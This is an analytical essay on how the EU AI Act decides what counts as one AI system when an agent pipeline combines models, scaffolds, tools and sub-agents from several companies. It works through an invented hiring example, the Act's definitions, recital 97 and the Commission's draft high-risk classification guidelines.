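# What counts as one AI system in law when an AI agent is built from many parts

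## How agent pipelines are built, and why the law needs a unit

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a task and the surrounding code carries it out through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, with little or no human involvement between steps. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists the usual parts: at least one generative model, software that gives the model tools and, in larger systems, several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. These parts often come from different companies.

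Laws on AI attach their duties to some unit, which in the European Union's AI Act is mostly the "AI system". When an agent contains parts from five or six sources, somebody has to decide whether it is one AI system or several before anyone can say which rules apply. The Act does not define an agent, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, interpret the omission as a deliberate choice to regulate systems whatever their architecture.

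### One application through the hiring pipeline

Companies already use agents for recruitment. LinkedIn's hiring assistant has a supervisor agent that hands work to intake and sourcing agents, each "good at one and only one job", according to VentureBeat's *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn's success with AI agents*. Siemens, Verizon and SAP were among the assistant's early customers, as Fortune's *No one can clearly define an AI agent* (2025) reports. The hiring pipeline below is an invented example whose parts are spread across several companies.

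Integrator sells a recruitment product built on a model from Modelmaker and a free, open-source agent library. It also buys two finished agents for the product, one from Parser that reads CVs and one from Ranker that ranks candidates. Employer uses the product and has connected its own email tool. Someone applies to Employer for a job as a payroll clerk.

The application arrives in Employer's recruitment inbox, and Integrator's scaffold picks it up. A scaffold is the ordinary code around a model. It writes the prompts, runs the actions specified in the model's output, stores notes between steps and determines when to stop. Integrator's programmers wrote only some of this code. Much of the routine code comes from the library, a package of reusable code that its authors publish for anyone to copy. The library runs inside Integrator's product, on Integrator's servers. Its authors do not see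 the application and probably do not know that Integrator exists.

The scaffold then sends Modelmaker's model a prompt with the job description, the application and a list of available helpers. The model is the trained network itself, and here it only turns input text into output text. It runs on Modelmaker's servers and returns a short plan that begins with a request to have the CV read. Modelmaker's computers therefore handle the prompt and the reply (the contract determines whether its staff may look at them), but they have no part in what happens between calls. The scaffold and model together form the orchestrator when they divide up the work in this way.

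The orchestrator hands the CV to Parser's agent, which makes that agent a sub-agent. Companies can connect their agents through a shared protocol such as Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that an agent publishes a card with its skills, address and login method. The caller sends it a task, follows the task's status and collects the result. The caller does not get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

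Parser's agent receives the CV and an instruction, runs on Parser's servers and returns a table of jobs, dates and qualifications. Integrator can see the table and the task's status as it changes from "submitted" to "working" to "completed". Parser can see the CV, but not the other candidates or what happens to its table. Suppose the CV has two columns and Parser's agent attaches the dates of one job to another. The table then shows a four-year gap in employment that the applicant never had.

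The orchestrator forwards the table to Ranker's agent, along with the vacancy and the tables for 59 other candidates. Ranker's agent marks the applicant down for the gap and returns a ranked list with the applicant in 41st place. Nobody at Ranker could have caught the mistake, because Ranker never received the CV. Integrator is the only company that handled the CV, the table and the list, and it can compare them only if its scaffold kept copies.

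Integrator's scaffold calls Modelmaker's model once more, to summarize the top ten applicants for Employer's recruiter. The scaffold then runs Employer's email tool. A tool is a function that a model can ask the scaffold to run. This tool runs on Employer's mail server and sends a polite two-paragraph rejection to every applicant below tenth place. Employer's staff connected it after they bought the product, and Integrator may not know it is there.

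Engineers' vocabulary does not show where one system ends and the next begins. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by whether they let a model perceive, reason or act. It lists sub-agents and third-party agents as tools for acting, alongside calendars and robotic arms. Parser's agent is therefore a tool to Integrator, although to Parser it is a complete product, quite possibly with its own model, scaffold and tools.

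This is an easy case because a person at Integrator picked Parser and Ranker in advance. Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes orchestrators that select specialist agents while the task is running, so no human chooses the combination. The companies involved typically keep no record of what passed between the agents. In its notice, NIST also treats the problem as unsolved, asking industry what documentation or data from upstream developers might help the companies that build on their work.

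### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) states.

The European Commission's *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four tiers. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are lawful only if they meet a long set of requirements. Systems in a third tier must meet transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images. Most of what companies sell falls into the fourth tier, which faces little or no regulation under the Act.

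The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a product that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety check, or a safety component of such a product. A system can also be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. Hiring is on that list, and the Commission gives the example of software that sorts CVs.

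High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Before the system goes on the market or into use, it must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. Independent bodies carry out some of these assessments, but among the Annex III uses they currently have a role only for biometric systems, so the company behind a hiring product does its own assessment.

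The Act divides most duties between two roles. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. At first sight, Integrator is the provider and Employer is the deployer.

A separate chapter sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. An agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, as Nannini and colleagues point out, and often two companies with different obligations. Modelmaker is responsible for the model under this chapter regardless of how Integrator uses it, and Integrator's use falls under another chapter.

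The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
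| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The postponement happened because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were late. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and then August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A high-risk system that is on the market before its compliance date stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

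The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act. It appears in an entry for "other emerging AI technologies", in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to check. The entry does not define the term or indicate how many systems an agentic product contains.

### Three jobs for the unit

A law like this needs a unit for classifying risk, making register entries and attributing incidents. The hiring pipeline suggests that the same unit may not work for all three.

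Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Parser's agent turns documents into tables, and Parser could argue that this, looked at alone, is clerical work. Ranker's agent ranks people for a job, which is one of the clearest high-risk uses in Annex III. If each part counts as its own system, the pipeline contains one high-risk system, perhaps two, plus some harmless software. Counting the whole pipeline gives one high-risk system that includes Parser's agent. The larger unit is attractive because otherwise a company could split a hiring decision into parts that each seem too minor to regulate. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) would treat a combined configuration as a single system if its joint output materially influences a decision about a person. But the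 guidelines are not binding, and they cover only classification, so they don't settle how to count systems for registers and incidents.

People use a register for different purposes. The rejected applicant may want to know which product sorted her application, and one entry under Integrator's name would tell her. A regulator who has found a flaw in Ranker's agent wants to find every product that contains it. If thirty companies have built the agent into their products, their thirty entries might not show that the products contain it. An entry for the agent itself would help, and Ranker would have reason to make one if it also sells the agent under its own name as a recruitment system. Parser might need an entry too, even if it is right that its agent is harmless. A provider must still register a system that has a listed use if it relies on the Act's exception for systems without significant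 risk, though the Omnibus shortened the form. The pipeline treated earlier as one system could therefore have three entries.

An incident investigation calls for a different unit again. Suppose that two-column CVs are the norm in one country, that applicants from there have been losing out for months, and that the harm is serious enough for the Act's rules on serious incidents to apply. An investigator has to establish which components ran. These include Employer's email tool, which Integrator never sold, so the relevant bundle is wider than the product in the register. The investigator also has to examine what each part did. Parser's agent got the dates wrong, Ranker deducted points for the resulting false gap, Integrator did not compare the table with the CV, and Employer let a tool send rejections that no human had read. Modelmaker's model accurately summarised a wrong ranking. At least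 four companies contributed to this one event, but the useful unit may be as small as a particular version of Parser's agent.

The number of systems could also determine which authority receives a serious incident report. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive supervision of systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same provider or corporate group, with some exceptions. Providers under that supervision send their serious incident reports to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Integrator and Modelmaker have no corporate tie, so a national authority would normally supervise the pipeline as a whole. But if Ranker's agent ran on a general-purpose model from Ranker's parent company and counted as a separate system, a report about it could go to the AI Office instead.

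### Counting systems and assigning responsibility

Even if the pipeline counts as one system, its provider and deployer have separate duties, Modelmaker still has its duties for the model, and suppliers such as Parser and Ranker have obligations too. Under Article 25(4), as the Omnibus amended it, the provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model, so the agent library's developers have no obligations to Integrator under this rule. The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of infringements that can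 lead to a fine.

The wording of that article presupposes that one AI system can be part of another. Ranker's agent could be both a system itself and part of Integrator's system, making Ranker the provider of the first and a supplier to the second. If Integrator bought both Parser and Ranker, the same three pieces of software would still run on the same servers and pass each other the same tables. One company would be responsible for them instead of three, but the number of systems need not change.

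Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task is to inventory an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, since these determine which laws apply. They doubt that providers should start from architecture. This seems right for the substance of the duties, since an agent that ranks candidates and drafts rejections is a hiring system however many sub-agents it has. But an inventory also needs a boundary. Someone has to list the rejection emails, and Integrator can hardly do that on its own if Employer never mentioned the tool that sends them.

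## Where the law draws the line between a model and a system

Any legal line between a model and a system has to start from the AI Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). According to the European Commission's online copy, *Article 3*, an AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

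The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

### The seven elements in the hiring pipeline

Every part of the pipeline is machine-based. The Commission counts hardware, such as processors and storage, as machine-based, along with operating systems and applications, so a rented server and Ranker's agent both qualify.

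The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet. A system meets it if it can produce an output that no human has controlled or exactly specified, even if a person has to supply every input by hand. Adaptiveness, the ability to change behaviour through learning while in use, is optional, so Parser's agent can be an AI system even if it never learns anything after the sale.

The fourth element, objectives, is internal to the system and differs from the system's intended purpose. In the Commission's example, an office assistant has the objective of answering questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. Parser's agent has the objective of matching the right dates to the right jobs, and its intended purpose is the use Parser describes in its instructions and sales material. Intended purpose matters later, for the risk category,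 but it doesn't affect whether the agent is an AI system under Article 3(1). A CV-reading agent therefore has the same status under that article whether it is intended for recruiters or historians.

The main test is whether the software can infer. The Commission interprets "infers how to" broadly, so that it includes the way developers built the system. They may have used machine learning, which derives patterns from data, or logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the definition. Modelmaker's model has the capacity to infer, and so do Parser's and Ranker's agents, assuming that each runs on a trained model. Employer's email tool does not, because it only sends a given text to a given address.

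The sixth element requires the system to produce outputs of the right kind, and the Commission uses hiring as an example. A suggestion of whom to hire is a recommendation if people will evaluate it and a decision if it takes effect automatically. Ranker's agent returns the same list of 60 names in either case. But Employer's email tool rejects everyone below tenth place before anyone has looked at their applications, which turns the bottom fifty places into decisions. Whether Ranker's output is a recommendation or a decision therefore depends on a tool that Ranker probably doesn't know about.

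The last element is influence on an environment. Virtual environments include data flows and software ecosystems, so Parser's table satisfies this element by changing what Ranker's agent receives, even if no human sees the table.

### What turns a model into a system

On these elements alone, Modelmaker's model would probably be an AI system too, because it runs on machines, infers, and returns text that affects other software. The European Commission expressly left the difference between systems and general-purpose models out of its definition guidelines, so they do not help here.

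The Act distinguishes models from systems in recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems.

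The original Article 3 has 68 definitions, but none for "AI model" or "component". The only class of model it defines is the general-purpose AI model. Under Article 3(63), such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market.

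Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a proxy. A model should normally count as general-purpose if two things are true:

- its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition;
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

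The amount of compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure can represent both. The threshold is about what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. This is low for a commercial language model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, only above 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold.

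The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these guidelines says that the threshold is not an absolute rule. A model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one below it may be general enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech generates text and is well over the threshold, but is not a general-purpose model because it does only one job. By the same reasoning, if Parser trained its own model with as much compute solely to turn CVs into tables, nobody would owe the Act's general-purpose model duties for it. Parser's agent would still be an AI system, because Article 3(1) sets no minimum size or generality.

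Article 3(66) adds a third term, the general-purpose AI system, which is an AI system built on a general-purpose model and suited to many purposes, whether people use it directly or developers build it into "other AI systems". If Modelmaker also sells a chat assistant, that assistant is a general-purpose AI system. Integrator's product probably is not, because Integrator built it only for hiring. The phrase "other AI systems" matters for counting because it confirms that one AI system can be part of another, as Article 25(4) presupposes.

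Recital 97 leaves unclear which interfaces turn a model into a system. It says companies can place a general-purpose model on the market through an API, an interface through which one program calls another, as Modelmaker does. An API alone cannot be enough to make a model into a system, or nearly every model sold this way would be one and the distinction would collapse, so the further components must do more than provide access to the model.

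It is unclear how much more a model needs to become an AI system. Suppose Modelmaker's API also searches the web and runs code on Modelmaker's servers before it returns an answer. Integrator would still think of this as buying a model, but Modelmaker would technically be supplying a model with a small scaffold and two tools, which looks a lot like an AI system.

### The Commission's answer on agents

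The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its help site for the Act, does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent will "typically" contain at least a general-purpose model. It will also be an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface, which the Commission considers a system component. The Commission therefore considers the existing definitions sufficient. It explains that it can hardly be more precise than "typically" because people use "agent" loosely for different kinds of artefact.

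Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that an AI agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1). But they define an agent as an AI system with certain additional features, such as planning and the use of tools, so the conclusion follows partly from the definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) limits the conclusion to "most AI agents".

The hedge is justified because some products with "agent" in their name may be fixed workflows without inference, which are not AI systems, and Parser's agent with its own narrow model would be an AI system without a general-purpose model. The Commission could also have given a stronger reason. An agent that works through a queue overnight may have no user interface, but it has a scaffold and tools, which are further components too.

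"Typically" also leaves open whether several agents working together are one system or several. The Commission does not address this question, though it notes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of multiple agents and that the relation between the two terms is still evolving. Someone could argue that if an agent constitutes an AI system, then three agents constitute three. But that argument relies heavily on a sentence about what an agent is, written in answer to a different question.

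The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues quoted that phrase in April 2026, and it remains in a version of the Commission's answer that includes the AI Omnibus's new dates. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines on the Act up to 20 July 2026, none of which is specifically about agents.

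### Scaffolds, libraries, tool servers and sub-agents

The definitions do not mention scaffolds, agent libraries or tool servers, so the answers in this table are inferences from the texts above.

| Part | By itself | In the hiring pipeline | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold of fixed rules | Neither system nor component | Component | Firm for code that only passes things on, weaker if the rules assess people |
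| Open-source agent library | Neither | Component | Firm, unless the package includes a model or a ready-made agent |
| Tool server without a model | Neither | Component, or part of the surroundings | Firm that it is not an AI system, open whether it belongs to one |
| Sub-agent with only a software interface | AI system | AI system inside another | Fairly firm for a product such as Parser's, weak for a temporary copy |

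Integrator's scaffold passes applications and tables along by rules that programmers wrote in advance. The European Commission places such software outside the definition of an AI system, giving the example of a database program that finds all customers who bought a certain product last month. But when the scaffold runs with the model, it is one of the further components that recital 97 requires. It is arguably the most important one, since without it nothing would carry out the model's plans.

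The answer is less certain if part of the assessment depends on the rules. Suppose Integrator asked experienced recruiters how they assess payroll clerks and wrote their answers into a scoring engine. The Commission treats expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded, as AI, and says they can use operations such as sorting, searching and matching. But it excludes a chess program that searches through moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules. The scoring engine resembles both, so it could be an AI system even without a trained model.

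Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Integrator's programmers may well have had a coding agent write the scaffold, in which case the exclusion, read literally, would not apply. This probably makes no difference, because a program must still infer something to meet the definition, and routing code does not infer just because a model wrote it. However, the Commission's emphasis on how developers build a system gives the opposite view a little support.

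An agent library in a public repository is a set of files. It receives no input and produces no output until somebody builds it into a program, and then it is a component like the rest of the scaffold. However, if a package includes a general-purpose model, its publisher may be placing that model on the market, since the European Commission lists software libraries as one way of doing so. Another package might contain a complete agent that needs only a login for someone's model before it can run. It is hard to say whether that is a component or a nearly finished AI system. The open-source exemption for suppliers does not settle the question, because it concerns their duties rather than what counts as a system.

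A tool server is a program that offers functions, such as sending an email or checking a calendar, to any agent with access to it. Without a model or any other means of inference, it is not an AI system. Article 25(4) supports this reading, since it lists tools separately from AI systems. Software that the tool connects to can still be an AI system. For example, the employer's mail server probably has a spam filter, which the Commission gives as an example of a system that learns from labelled data. The filter affects hiring only if it blocks an applicant's reply.

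It is much less clear whether the email tool is part of the hiring system or part of its surroundings. The rejections can be described either as emails that the pipeline sends through one of its own components, or as the effect of the pipeline's output on an outside mail server, which would be part of the virtual environment in Article 3(1). Control would be a sensible test, and it would put Employer's tool outside Integrator's product, but the definition does not mention control.

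Parser's agent has no screen or chat window, and only other software can reach it. But recital 97 gives a user interface only as an example of the components that turn a model into a system, and Parser has added other components to its model. Article 3(1) does not require a human user, and Article 3(66) describes systems meant for integration into other systems. Parser's and Ranker's agents are therefore very probably AI systems in their own right.

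This argument gets weaker the less a supplier adds. Ranker's agent might be just Modelmaker's model with a one-page prompt, behind an API. A regulator would probably still treat it as a system because Ranker sells rankings and not a model, but that conclusion would rest more on the product's function than on its parts.

Temporary sub-agents are even harder to classify. An orchestrator can create one by calling the same model again with a new prompt and a separate set of notes, and the sub-agent disappears when its task ends. It may meet all seven elements, as Parser's agent does. But nobody developed it as a product or sold it under a name, and if each sub-agent were an AI system, the number of systems in a product could change from minute to minute.

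### A definition that does not count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an extreme version in a story set in 2030. A home user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model. Small open-source agents examine the router, and the home's smart speaker helps to coordinate. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story has, and whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

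Their concern is liability, but Article 3(1) would not settle which parts make up the AI system either. In the hiring pipeline, Parser's agent, Ranker's agent and Employer's email tool exchange data only through the orchestrator, so any working combination of two or more parts must include it. There are seven such combinations and four single parts, which makes eleven candidates for "the AI system". Only the email tool on its own fails the definition. The other ten each contain something that infers, and adding software that does not infer would not change that.

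The definition identifies what kind of thing an AI system is but mostly leaves open how to count them. Together with recital 97, it sets a lower limit by excluding a tool or a model on its own, but it sets no upper limit. A definition of "house" would have a similar gap if it fit both a single terraced house and the whole terrace.

Article 3(1) covers systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, so one could object that a system is whatever somebody designed as a whole. This test would exclude accidental combinations, but it would still yield four systems here: the agent Parser designed, the agent Ranker designed, the product Integrator designed around both, and the arrangement Employer designed by adding the email tool. Some of these systems are inside others, which Article 3(66) permits.

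Most of the ten candidates are excluded for a more practical reason, which is that the Act's main duties fall on providers and nobody markets a combination such as the orchestrator with Parser's agent but without Ranker's. This exclusion comes from the definition of a provider in Article 3(3), and the result depends on how companies package their products.

The Commission has a rule for counting general-purpose models. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that it is difficult to tell where one model ends, because a provider may compress a model, merge it with another or use it to train a smaller one. It therefore treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on a large body of data. Anything the same provider develops from that run is still the same model. (A separate test, set at one third of the original training compute, covers changes by other companies.)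 If Modelmaker releases a cheap version in March and a better one in June, both from the same run, it has one model, even if Integrator's invoices list two.

An equivalent rule for systems would need an event that marks the start of a new system, but an agent pipeline has no obvious counterpart to a pre-training run. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies on an unstated assumption that people can draw meaningful boundaries around systems and models at deployment, and that this assumption can easily fail for agents that act and adapt on their own. If Integrator's orchestrator selected its sub-agents during each task, different sets of sub-agents could process two applicants for the same job.

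## When several AI systems are classified as one

The definition of an AI system does not settle how to count systems, but the European Commission has proposed a rule for counting them when deciding whether something is high-risk. Under paragraph 75 of its draft classification guidelines, in the part on Annex III uses, several AI systems that belong to a more complex one count as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision".

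### Paragraphs 75 and 76

The European Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts. Suppose a company sells employers three small AI programs. One copies the work history from a CV into a table, another counts how many of the vacancy's requirements appear in the table, and the third sorts the applicants by that number. Each program seems to do clerical work, but together they rank people for a job. Under paragraph 75, a regulator would assess them together.

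If the parts are set up for a use listed in Annex III, the whole combination is high-risk. A part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the overall system influences "key aspects" of the decisions people make with it. Integrator therefore can't leave Parser's agent out of its high-risk system by arguing that the agent only fills in tables.

The Commission extends the principle to agentic systems whose parts coordinate through linked actions, as long as these "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". This doesn't change the result for the hiring pipeline, which paragraph 75 would cover anyway. But it blocks an argument Integrator might otherwise make, that the orchestrator works out the steps itself and so nobody configured the parts as a unit.

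The words "individual decision" suit hiring, credit and public benefits, where the output concerns a particular person. They suit some other Annex III uses less well, such as AI in the water supply, where a group of agents might regulate pipe pressure without making decisions about any person. For those uses, the Commission would presumably rely on its broader sentence about components configured for a listed use.

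Paragraph 76 limits the rule in two ways. First, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence the examination of someone's case. An agent that only acknowledges receipt of applications could keep its exemption on this basis. Second, a function falls outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is separable, went into service independently and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose. This would probably exclude the grammar checker in the recruiter's word processor.

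The Commission does not define "genuinely separable". An engineer would call Parser's agent highly separable, because it runs on another company's servers and Integrator could replace it with a competitor's. But its table feeds the ranking, so it fails the other condition, which is about feeding outputs. Most parts of an agent pipeline are separable in the engineer's sense, so that other condition will probably decide most cases.

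### Still a draft

The European Commission published the guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Nothing suggests that it had done so by late November.

The Commission also planned to take the draft back to the AI Board, which brings together the member states, before adopting it. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026), a report on the meeting of 18 November, does not list the guidelines among the topics, and the board expects to meet next in early March. The Commission could still consult the board in writing, so it could still adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

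More advice on agents may follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, whose members represent commercial and non-commercial interests, discussed agents in November as a possible topic for its work.

The passages on agents need more editing. For example, paragraph 90 refers readers to paragraph 72 for the rule on agentic systems, but paragraph 72 is about the term "natural persons". The European Commission evidently meant paragraph 75.

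### Exemptions for minor tasks

Parser's best argument comes from Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk rules even though its use is on the Annex III list. (It does not apply to AI in regulated products.) There are four grounds, and a system needs to meet only one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, detecting duplicates or turning unstructured data into structured data.
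- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. AI could polish a rejection letter that a recruiter has written, but it could not change the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An audit of anonymised hiring data for signs of bias would qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

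A provider that meets one of these conditions does not have to show separately that its system is low-risk. But the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly and requires that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Providers assess their own systems, but they must document their reasoning and register the exempted system. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can reverse the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

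Parser's agent closely matches the wording of the procedural ground because it turns a CV into a table. The Commission gives a very similar example of an exempt system, one that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the ground for preparatory tasks, which is another detail to fix in the final version.

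A system loses the exemption when it starts to evaluate. According to the European Commission, a system that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", or gives them a score, does more than a procedural task. Similarly, under the preparatory ground, a system may supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not a recommendation on a specific case. If Parser added a column to its table that flagged unexplained gaps in employment, its agent would resemble one of the Commission's high-risk examples, a background-check system that alerts recruiters to such gaps.

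A small change in what a program does can therefore change its category. The Commission exempts a program from the high-risk category if it only writes a job description using tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. The program is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, or if it also compares CVs with the description it wrote and recommends candidates.

Human review rarely helps a provider take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Commission does not accept it as a reason to exempt them. The extent of human involvement matters only as evidence that a system's task is procedural or preparatory, or merely improves finished work. Ranker's agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads ten summaries before choosing whom to interview.

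None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's performance at work, reliability or health. Ranker's agent does this whenever it predicts how well an applicant would do the job. Parser's agent only rearranges the same data. The European Commission accepts that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement.

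Profiling someone other than the applicant can also rule out the exemption. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in recruitment decisions, a task that could be exempt on its own. The system is not exempt because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

Paragraph 75 is also less important than it first appears, because the Act itself denies an exemption to systems that profile people. If the hiring pipeline is one system, that system profiles applicants and cannot be exempt. A regulator would need the non-binding guidelines only to show, as an earlier step, that Parser's agent belongs to the system.

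### Systems sold for any purpose

An exemption matters only if a system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Because the provider describes that purpose, it might hope to avoid Annex III by never mentioning hiring.

Paragraph 12, in the general part of the draft, would make that difficult. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

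Modelmaker might sell a chat assistant as well as its model. If it advertises the assistant for any office task, the assistant would be high-risk because a manager could use it to rank job applicants. To avoid this, Modelmaker would have to clearly exclude hiring in all its materials and remove any demonstration in which a manager sorts applicants. It would have to do the same for the other Annex III uses that the assistant could handle, such as marking exams and scoring borrowers. Parser would face the same problem if it sold its agent as a tool for reading any document. But paragraph 12 is about systems, so it would not make Modelmaker's model high-risk.

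One can object that this stretches the Act. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission relies on foreseeability to widen the intended purpose. Article 25(1) also has a rule for companies that turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The legislators would hardly have needed that rule if most general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start.

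The Commission could reply that ranking CVs with an assistant sold for any office task is ordinary use, not misuse, and that Article 25(1) would still cover systems whose providers had properly excluded hiring. This reply is convincing when the sales material shows a recruiter at work. It is weaker when the material mentions no particular use, because Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider has specified, and leaving the use open does not clearly count as specifying every use.

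### The hiring pipeline, classified twice

In the view of the law firm Bristows, an orchestrator and its specialist sub-agents may be one system or several, depending on whether the sub-agents reach the market independently or function only as internal components. It adds that the answer affects how many conformity assessments the law requires.

In the table below, Parser and Ranker also sell their agents to other customers for recruitment, under their own names. In the first column, the pipeline counts as a single system that replaces its parts.

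| Part of the pipeline | One system, as in paragraph 75 | Separately marketed systems, as in Bristows |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's agent | Part of Integrator's system, no exemption | Separate system, probably exempt |
| Ranker's agent | Part of Integrator's system | Separate system, high-risk |
| Integrator's product | High-risk, with both agents inside it | Separate system, high-risk |
| Modelmaker's model | Component, with its own duties under the model rules | Component, with its own duties under the model rules |
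| Employer's email tool | Not an AI system | Not an AI system |
| High-risk systems | 1 | 2 |
| Conformity assessments | 1, by Integrator | 2, by Integrator and Ranker |

Integrator might dispute its classification in the right-hand column. Without the two agents, its software mostly passes data around and summarises ten applicants, which Integrator could call preparatory work. If a regulator agreed, only Ranker's agent would be high-risk. But Integrator sells a product for ranking applicants, and its sales material counts towards the intended purpose, so the better answer seems to be that Integrator's system is high-risk too.

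The ranking work is high-risk under both readings, which differ mainly in how they treat Parser's agent. If the pipeline is one system, Integrator's assessment has to cover the tables, and its testers might notice the problem with two-column CVs before anyone misses out on a job. If the agents are separate systems, Parser's agent needs no assessment, Ranker may test its own agent only with accurate tables, and Integrator could treat the tables as another company's output.

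Both readings can also apply at once. Paragraph 75 combines the parts to classify Integrator's product, but the product Ranker sells to everybody else still counts as a system of its own. Ranker would need an assessment for it even if Integrator had never bought it. Since the Act allows one AI system to be part of another, there are most likely two high-risk systems and two assessments, with Integrator's assessment also covering Parser's agent.

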